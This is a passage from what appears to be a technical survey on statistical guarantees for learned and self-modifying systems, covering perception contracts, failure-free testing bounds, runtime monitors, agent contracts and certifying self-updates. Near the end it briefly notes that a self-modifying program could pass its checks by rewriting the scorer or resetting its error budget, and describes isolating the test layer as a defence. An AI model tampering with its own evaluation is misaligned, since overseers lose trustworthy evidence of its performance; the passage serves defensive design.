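The first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The contract covers speeds up to 5.4 metres per second. The car has a radar guaranteed for vehicles at least 1.8 metres wide, a laser guaranteed in weather without rain or snow, and a camera with no guarantee. A filter takes the median of the three distances.

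The researchers proved in Lean that accurate distances and working brakes keep the car far enough away. They assumed that full braking slows the car as expected on at least 99% of runs. To estimate distance, a filter takes the median of three readings, which is within 0.1 metres of the truth if at least two of the readings are. The researchers proved the filter's behaviour in Lean and assumed the manufacturers' guarantees. The proof and guarantees together cover about 35% of the scenes, those with a wide car and clear weather. The researchers tested the perception contract on the other 65%.

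For comparison, they also tested the perception contract on all scenes. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation.

| | All scenes tested | Proof for 35% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Runs counted without simulation | 0 | 2,152 |
| Violations of the perception contract | 220 | 197 |
| Measured success of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
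| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The percentages exclude the roughly 13% of runs that the tool rejected. The 94.59% in the last row comes from the composition rule (95.59% + 99% − 100%) and has a confidence of 99.8%. Vin and colleagues report that the combined analysis gave a better bound after 15 minutes than full testing did after eight hours.

However, a proof can tighten the bound but cannot change how often perception fails, so both columns should show about the same measured success rate. The rates differ by far more than chance would explain, and the lower bound in the second column is above the success rate that full testing measured. If perception never failed in the proved scenes, full testing should have found failures in about 3.5% of runs, but it found them in 6.1%. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violate their assumed guarantees, or the two sets of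 runs differed in some other way. If the sensors do violate those guarantees, the tighter bound is wrong even though the tool applied every rule correctly.

The second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, does not have this problem. The drone must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must approach them when it is too far away. Proofs, together with assumed specifications for the sensors and flight, covered 53% of the scenes. Testing the whole drone for eight hours gave 1,752 runs without a failure, which put a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success. With the proofs, the tool simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes, which raised the bound to 99.81%. Both bounds have 99.9% confidence. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and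 Lean checks them in the same way as handwritten proofs.

Neither study used a neural network. The car's camera reading, for example, was the true distance plus a little random noise. The studies therefore demonstrate the method of combining evidence, but their numbers are not measurements of any real perception system. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

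### What failure-free tests can establish

The drone's bound comes from a short calculation. If a trial fails with probability q, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99.9% confidence it becomes 6.9, so after 1,752 failure-free flights the failure rate could still be as high as 0.39%.

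Suppose a robot's risk of a perception failure over 1,000 steps must be at most 1%. Because the risk accumulates over the steps, the probability of failure at each step can be at most about 0.00001. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials if none fail, and more if any do.

| Failures observed | Upper bound on q | Trials needed for q ≤ 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
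| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |

Engineers can also treat a whole run as one trial. After 300 failure-free runs of 1,000 steps each, the risk per run is at most 1%. This takes the same 300,000 steps, but only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them. If the operator wants a 1% risk over 1,000 drone flights, each flight counts as one step in the calculation. Simulating 300,000 flights at the pace of the drone study would take about 57 days, or 27 with the help of the proofs.

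A bound from whole runs applies only to the controller used in those runs. A failure probability for single steps would be more useful if engineers could reuse it with any controller, as the simulation theorem for the office allowed. But tests of single steps do not provide the kind of bound the theorem requires.

### An average is not a bound at every state

A test result is an average over the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's error as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it misjudges. The δ in the simulation theorem, however, has to cover even the worst pair of states.

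A warehouse robot might have 1,000 possible positions and a camera that always misjudges the distance ahead at just one of them, because of a glossy door. Tests at randomly chosen positions would show a failure rate of about 0.1%, but the only bound δ on the probability of failure that holds at every position is 1.

If a controller visits all positions equally often, perception will fail on 0.1% of steps. But suppose the misjudged distance makes the robot back away from the door. From its new position it sees that the way is clear, so it returns, misjudges the distance again, and backs away again. The robot is at the door on every second step, so perception fails on half the steps. If the door were one of ten million positions, 300,000 random tests would have a 97% chance of missing it, but perception would still fail on half of this controller's steps.

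If no state is more than κ times as frequent in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most κ times the average rate in testing. For the robot with 1,000 positions, κ is 500, and the bound equals the actual failure rate of 50%. An engineer who wants a failure rate of 0.00001 and allows for κ = 10 needs about three million failure-free trials instead of 300,000.

Perception contracts address the problem by describing the allowed errors separately for each state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define such a contract as a function M that gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

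- Conformance: in every state x and every environment in a stated range, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the controlled system is safe if perception may return any estimate in M(x).

If both hold, the perception system strictly refines M, and the system is safe for runs of any length. The sets can be large where the camera is poor, if the controller can tolerate it. At the glossy door, M would have to include the wrong distance, and the proof of correctness would show whether this is dangerous.

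Proving conformance is difficult. Li and colleagues fit M to sampled data and infer what share of estimates conform to it, which is again an average over a chosen distribution. With 95% confidence, the true share is at most √(1.5/n) below the share in n samples. A margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 samples, and a margin of 0.00001 would take 15 billion. The bound for failure-free tests requires far fewer samples, but it does not apply here because the fitting method deliberately leaves a small share of samples outside M.

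Li and colleagues tried the approach on an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out and on a drone that flies through a series of gates. When the method cannot prove safety for a range of environments, it narrows the range or searches for a counterexample. It found, for example, that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. Narrowing the range means that the guarantee covers fewer conditions, and someone has to make sure that the aircraft lands only in those.

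A perception contract can also correct errors while the system runs. Because the true state is unknown at that point, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) inverts M to infer every state that could have produced an estimate y. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. If the camera reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

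Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected system was unsafe. It made 33 of them safe and increased the time to complete the task by 2.8% on average. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to sets that did not contain the true state. The correction depends on a second neural network, which learned these sets from data.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. If 999 test errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the next error will be no larger than the 990th with probability at least 99%, provided that it comes from the same distribution. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest using state-dependent versions in perception contracts. One simple version divides the states into regions and calculates a limit for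 each. But a failure probability of 0.00001 requires at least 99,999 test errors per region, or about 100 million for 1,000 regions. That probability is also still an average over each region, so if a region contains a door and many harmless positions, errors near the door could exceed the limit much more often than the average.

### When the distribution changes

Changing one component can alter the inputs that another receives. Vin and colleagues credit contracts with letting developers recheck only the components they have changed. This holds for proofs, which cover every run, but test results apply to the distribution of runs that the whole system produces, and the composition rule requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution. If new braking software follows the car in front more closely, the camera sees that car from distances that were rare in the old tests, so developers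 have to test perception again even though nobody has changed it. The metric based on randomly drawn programs also depended on patterns of use.

The National Academies distinguish three causes of a mismatch between training and use: the training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system will operate, they may come from a simulator, or rare cases may become common, as when a hospital with many military veterans adopts a system trained at a university hospital. The factor κ can allow for the last cause if engineers can estimate the change, but not for an input that never occurred in testing, such as a new kind of vehicle, because κ is then infinite.

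A runtime monitor is meant to detect inputs for which the evidence does not hold. Bensalem and colleagues (2023) propose one that records how a network represents past inputs and groups similar ones into boxes. It accepts a decision if the new input falls into a box where the network did well, and rejects it if the network did badly there. Each box has its own error bound. For example, 300 results in a box, all correct, would give 95% confidence that the failure rate there is at most 1%. For the limits on 1,000 boxes to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each box would need about 990 correct results.

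This monitor relies on samples, whereas the check module in the ACAS Xu hybrid looked up a proved result. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the monitor's error bounds into one guarantee to future work. They also note that a monitor that rejects every decision is perfectly safe, so developers have to report how often the monitor accepts a decision as well as how often it is right.

Monitors also make mistakes. A car permitted to drive itself only in clear weather must be able to recognise fog, but if it uses a learned camera system for this, fog may cause both the monitor and the perception system it checks to fail. The National Academies explain that detecting new objects is hard because a network learns only the features its training task required. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent it as a familiar object.

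When the monitor rejects a decision, the system also needs an alternative. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design in which a simpler, verified controller takes over from the learned one. A slow vehicle may only need to stop, but an aircraft close to the runway needs a fallback that can fly without relying on the estimate the monitor has just rejected.

### Contracts for language-model agents

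A language-model agent uses a language model to plan and to call tools such as a payment system. Its task seldom has an exact reference either, but each tool call leaves a record. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised limit. The agent satisfies the contract if every sequence of tool calls it can produce meets the guarantee or violates the assumption. Software can use the records to check such a contract during a run, because comparing a refund with a limit is much easier than deciding whether an image contains a car.

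Checking one run does not establish how often an agent will comply. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a probabilistic definition for this. Their contracts contain hard constraints, which the agent must never violate, and soft ones, from which it may recover. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if, given its preconditions:

- with probability at least p, it violates no hard constraint during the session;
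- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here δ is a tolerated shortfall, not a failure probability. The recovery condition limits what may happen after a deviation, much as a carefully written concession does.

Other papers use the same name for different conditions. *AgentAssay* (2026), which links test results to these contracts, requires the success rate over k consecutive observations to exceed p and a measure of drift to stay below δ. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − δ as a confidence and k as the length of a window. A certificate under one definition does not show that the others hold.

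The first version of the framework combined agents by multiplying their probabilities of success, which assumes that their successes are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and they judged the results with ordinary code. In a third of the tasks both agents used the same model, Mistral Small, and in the rest the second agent used a different model.

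When both agents used the same model, they failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association but did not remove it, and choosing one from a different company did not consistently help further. Part of the effect could come from the first agent passing on bad work, but agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together.

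The effect of correlated failures depends on how the agents work together. If both must succeed, correlation raises their joint success rate. The pair succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying their separate success rates predicts 38.1%. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, assuming independence makes the pair look much safer than it is.

ScenicProver's composition rule needs no such assumption, but its lower bound on the overall success rate quickly becomes useless as agents are added. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the bound is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together, and calculate the lowest overall success rate the measurements allow. For four agents and 717 tasks, this gave a guaranteed rate of 24.6% from single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when they added triples. All four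 agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Since all four had worked on the same tasks, counting joint successes would have given a bound of about 50% at 95% confidence. Their method is useful when nobody has run the complete system.

Bensalem and colleagues (2026) propose contracts that degrade gradually. If the surroundings violate an assumption by at most ε, the guarantee should weaken by no more than a proportional amount. This would bring approximate refinement to contracts, but it requires a distance between behaviours. Such a distance is easy to define for temperatures or positions but not for language, because deleting "not" from an instruction changes little text and reverses the meaning. The researchers acknowledge that a suitable distance is still missing.

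Both groups limit their probabilities to the model that produced the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues also restrict each certificate to the tested mix of tasks and arrangement of agents. When a supplier updates the model behind an agent, the contract can stay the same, but its owners have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

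## A program that keeps changing itself

Some programs now change themselves repeatedly. They generate edits to their own prompts, code or learned parts, test each edited version on a set of tasks, and install it if it scores well enough. Even if each version closely resembles the one before it, the latest may have little in common with the first.

### How small changes add up

Exact refinements can be chained without introducing error, but each approximate refinement can add some. Suppose a learned thermostat retrains itself once a week, and each new version sets a temperature within 0.02 degrees of what the previous version would have set. Its setting can differ from the original version's by up to 0.04 degrees after two changes and 1 degree after 50.

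By the triangle inequality, the difference can't exceed 1.0 degrees, and it reaches 1.0 only if all 50 changes are 0.02 degrees in the same direction. If each change went up or down by 0.02 at random, the difference would typically be about 0.14 degrees. But a thermostat that retrains to save energy may well set a slightly lower temperature every time. Rates of disagreement add up in the same way. If each version of the bank's digit reader disagrees with the one before on at most 0.1% of images, the fiftieth replacement may disagree with the original on up to 5%.

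Engineers can prevent this drift by comparing every version with the original. All versions then stay within 0.02 degrees of it, but none can correct an original that was wrong by half a degree. A fixed specification, such as keeping the room between 20 and 22 degrees, lets later versions improve on the original and still limits the drift.

A system can also combine a moving reference with a fixed one. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) does this for drones that keep learning in flight. It limits how far a drone's weights may move in one step, and a separate contract requires the drone's safety output in dangerous situations to stay exactly what it was with the initial weights.

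### Approving updates to medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration outlined a framework that would let manufacturers deploy some updates to medical software based on machine learning without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates several policies for approving updates to a classifier, judged by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A policy approves an update if tests show that neither measure has fallen by more than 0.05 and at least one has risen.

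In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125. The measure that was lowered switched with each update, so every two updates made both measures worse. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average specificity at the end. The sensitivities were almost the same.

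| Policy | Slow decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the original | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed what drug researchers call bio-creep, in which each product is only slightly worse than the last but the losses accumulate. Comparing with the original version failed in the second simulation because the software soon became so much better than it that even a bad update could pass. That policy approved about 43 versions, including many that undid earlier gains.

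The policy in the last row avoids both problems. Unless a test goes wrong, a new version can fall at most 0.05 below the best approved one on either measure, however many updates there have been. But the policy relies on the ranking of versions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change repeatedly, the policy ended with a specificity of 0.63, while keeping the original version gave 0.77.

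### Correct wherever the old program was

Averages such as sensitivity can improve even if the new version misses some patients whom the old one detected. Ali Mili and colleagues developed a stricter criterion called relative correctness, under which the new program must be correct on every input where the old one was. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016), in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, define it using a program's competence domain, the set of inputs on which it meets the specification. For two deterministic programs P and P′, with competence domains CD(P) and CD(P′),

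P′ is more-correct than P if CD(P) ⊆ CD(P′)

The term includes programs that are equally correct. P′ may give a different answer from P as long as both answers are acceptable. For programs with several possible outputs, the definition also forbids new wrong outputs on inputs in P's competence domain.

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the input is a natural number s and the output must lie between s² and s³.

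| Program's output | Inputs on which it is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 and 1 |
| 2s³ − 3s² + 2 | 1 and 2 |
| s² | all |

Returning s is more-correct than returning 0. The third program handles 2, which the second does not, but it fails on 0, so neither is more-correct than the other. Returning s² is more-correct than any of them.

Relative correctness is transitive, so after 50 accepted changes the program still handles every input that the original handled. It is therefore at least as reliable as the original under every distribution of inputs. A higher average score doesn't guarantee this, because the distribution may shift towards inputs on which the new program is worse.

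Diallo and colleagues illustrate the growth in reliability with programs that write a number n as x² − y². The first rounds √n up to get x and sets y to 0, which works only for perfect squares. The second also checks whether x² − n is a perfect square, so it can find 91 = 10² − 3². The third keeps trying larger values of x and can also find 33 = 7² − 4². Of the 7,500 numbers up to 10,000 that have a solution, the three programs solve about 1.3%, 13% and 100%. A developer who needs only a certain reliability can stop before the program is fully correct.

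Refinement is stricter, because the new program must be more-correct with respect to every specification. Suppose a program adds y to x and then sets y to 0, but the specification concerns only x. A program that adds y to x and leaves y unchanged is equally correct, but it does not refine the first.

Diallo and colleagues observe that retrenchment and approximate refinement both replace refinement on the way from a specification to a program. Their own approach, relative correctness, works in the opposite direction, starting with a program that handles no input and adding to its competence. Benabdelali and colleagues add that being less-correct can count as retrenchment with a suitable concession. For deterministic programs that always finish, the new program can serve as the abstract model and the old one as the concrete model. The output relation then requires both outputs to be correct,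 and the concession covers the inputs on which the old program was wrong.

Benabdelali and colleagues admit that a small gain in correctness may require a large rewrite, and that developers must verify much of the new code at each step. Learned components add a further difficulty, because nobody can list the images that the digit reader gets right, and retraining can correct some answers while spoiling others. Practical systems therefore use a weaker standard. *Self-Harness* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that edits the instructions and code around its own language model. The agent keeps an edit that improves performance without "unacceptable regressions" on held-out tasks, so it may accept some losses.

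### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for learned components. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets a total error budget β, which limits the chance that the program ever accepts a change that brings no improvement.

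Let U(s) be the average score of version s on a fixed distribution of tasks. Before the k-th test, the program freezes its current version s and the candidate c, and reserves part of the budget, αₖ. Only then does it draw the test data. It installs c if the test rejects the hypothesis U(c) ≤ U(s) at level αₖ, meaning that a candidate with no advantage would pass with probability at most αₖ. As long as

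α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ β

the probability of even one false acceptance is at most β, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. One suitable schedule is αₖ = β/(k(k + 1)). With β = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Tests that candidates fail use up the budget too.

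If there are no false acceptances, every installed change raises U, so small losses cannot build up as they do with a tolerance. Wu and colleagues warn that losses would accumulate again if the test permitted slight deterioration.

They applied the rule to a network that sorts images into 100 classes. In each of two rounds, they trained three candidates from the current version at different learning rates and selected the best on development data. They compared this candidate with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The test counts only draws on which exactly one version is right. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability that it is the right one on each such draw is at most ½.

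| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Error level | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| Gain on development data (percentage points) | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| Draws on which only the candidate was right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Draws on which only the current version was right | 954 | 405 |
| Decision | install | keep the current version |

On a further 12,804 images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 points. Despite the first gain, the new version was not more-correct than the old one in Mili's sense, because it misclassified 954 draws that the old one had classified correctly. A user whose images resembled those would have been worse off with the new version.

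One run with two tests cannot show how often the method makes mistakes, so Wu and colleagues also simulated thousands of runs of 40 rounds. In one simulation, the program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When it adopted any change that did better on a sample of eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level without a total budget worked equally well and needed slightly fewer comparisons.

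In another simulation, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless, because the changes had no effect. When the available improvements were small, the program accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.3 without it. The budget therefore achieves the promised error rate, but these experiments give little evidence that it produces better programs than separate tests do.

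Wu and colleagues also no longer count the gains they reported earlier on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified, because the published error bounds do not support them.

### The cost of certifying every version

An error budget also works with a fixed specification. Suppose each new digit reader must have a failure rate below 0.001, and the chance of ever certifying one that does not must be at most 0.05. A simple schedule halves the budget at each change, so the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0125 and so on. By the calculation for failure-free tests, the k-th version must pass about

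n = ln(1/αₖ) / 0.001

trials without a failure. The table compares halving with the schedule β/(k(k + 1)).

| Change | Trials with halving | Trials with β/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 10th | 9,900 | 7,700 |
| 50th | 37,700 | 10,800 |

With halving, the first ten changes together need about 68,000 trials. Longer tests also reject more good versions. A reader with a failure rate of 0.0001, ten times better than required, has a 69% chance of passing the first test but only a 37% chance of passing the tenth.

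Wu and colleagues prove that a budget of this kind can eventually stop a program from modifying itself. If the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the program accepts only finitely many changes. Gathering more evidence for later tests can avoid this, though the amount required keeps growing.

### Reusing the test data

Collecting 68,000 new labelled images is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the old ones. Each result then gives the program information about the test set, and later versions may fit that set's peculiarities.

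Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tries 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and kept changing the model in whatever direction had passed. Quality was measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Testing each change at the 10% level approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the reported AUC gain was at least 0.02, although the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Procedures that corrected for test data reuse kept the error rate at 10%.

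The simplest correction is to count every model the developer might submit. The developer can react to a pass or a fail after each test, so ten tests allow for 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different models. Dividing the budget of 0.05 among them gives each a level of about 0.00005, which requires 9,900 failure-free trials. A single set of 9,900 images could serve all ten changes to the digit reader, instead of 68,000 fresh ones. This works only if the program learns nothing except whether each version passed, because if it can see which images it misread, it can train on them.

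Feng and colleagues consider this correction too cautious for the small test sets common in medicine. They improve on it by reusing the error level of each approved change in later tests and by accounting for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 15 tests, where most of the changes were useful, the simple correction approved two changes on average and their best method approved 5.5.

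Self-modifying agents often use no correction. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) studied agents built on small language models. A separate model proposed revisions to each agent's prompt, and the agent kept any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. Even when no real improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run. Checks on 120 other problems showed that 72–100% of the accepted revisions brought no gain, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points.

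ZayxShawn's remedy treats each comparison as a bet. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new prompt solves a problem, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row. If the new prompt is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even though the test can stop at any time. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so 50 useless candidates could lead to 2.5 false acceptances on average. The proof also does not cover reusing the same problems to develop later candidates.

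### Choosing the version that passes

Fresh data do not solve the problem if a program makes many candidates and reports only the one that passes. Suppose it produces 50 digit readers, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.001, and tests each on its own 3,700 new images. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 72%. All 50 tests therefore have to count against the budget.

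Selection also exaggerates improvements. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), an agent that evolved the software around its language model gained 36.6 percentage points on the tasks used for selection, but only 20.0 on held-out tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, test each batch of candidates under one error level, and the levels of successive batches add up to a fixed total. All candidates run on the same tasks in the same random order, so the program runs the current version only once per task. The test can require an improvement on some tasks and no loss on others. It stops when it finds a suitable candidate or has ruled them all out.

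Their method can also reuse scores from earlier rounds. Before drawing the random order, it uses them to predict how each candidate will compare with the current version on each task. Bad predictions make the test longer but do not raise its error rate, because the method checks them against new results. In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own prompt, the method read 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made every decision correctly. A method that used only the highest and lowest possible values for the missing scores had to read 39.9%.

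However, the guarantee from Wang and colleagues covers only decisions about a fixed set of tasks, and a program can improve on those tasks without improving on new ones. The image experiment by Wu and colleagues has the same limit, because its certificate covers only the pool from which they drew the test images.

The program must also be unable to change the test. Wu and colleagues put the scoring software, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer outside its control. Otherwise a program could pass by rewriting the scorer or resetting its budget after every failure. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also restricts the agent, which can modify a small adapter and the software around its frozen language model but not the model.

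The tasks can change even when the test is protected. A program that becomes better at easy requests may start to receive harder ones, and U then no longer describes its work. Whenever the distribution changes, Wu and colleagues require a new argument that the tests are valid, and they point out that Sengupta does not prove that a system that alters its own data is safe.
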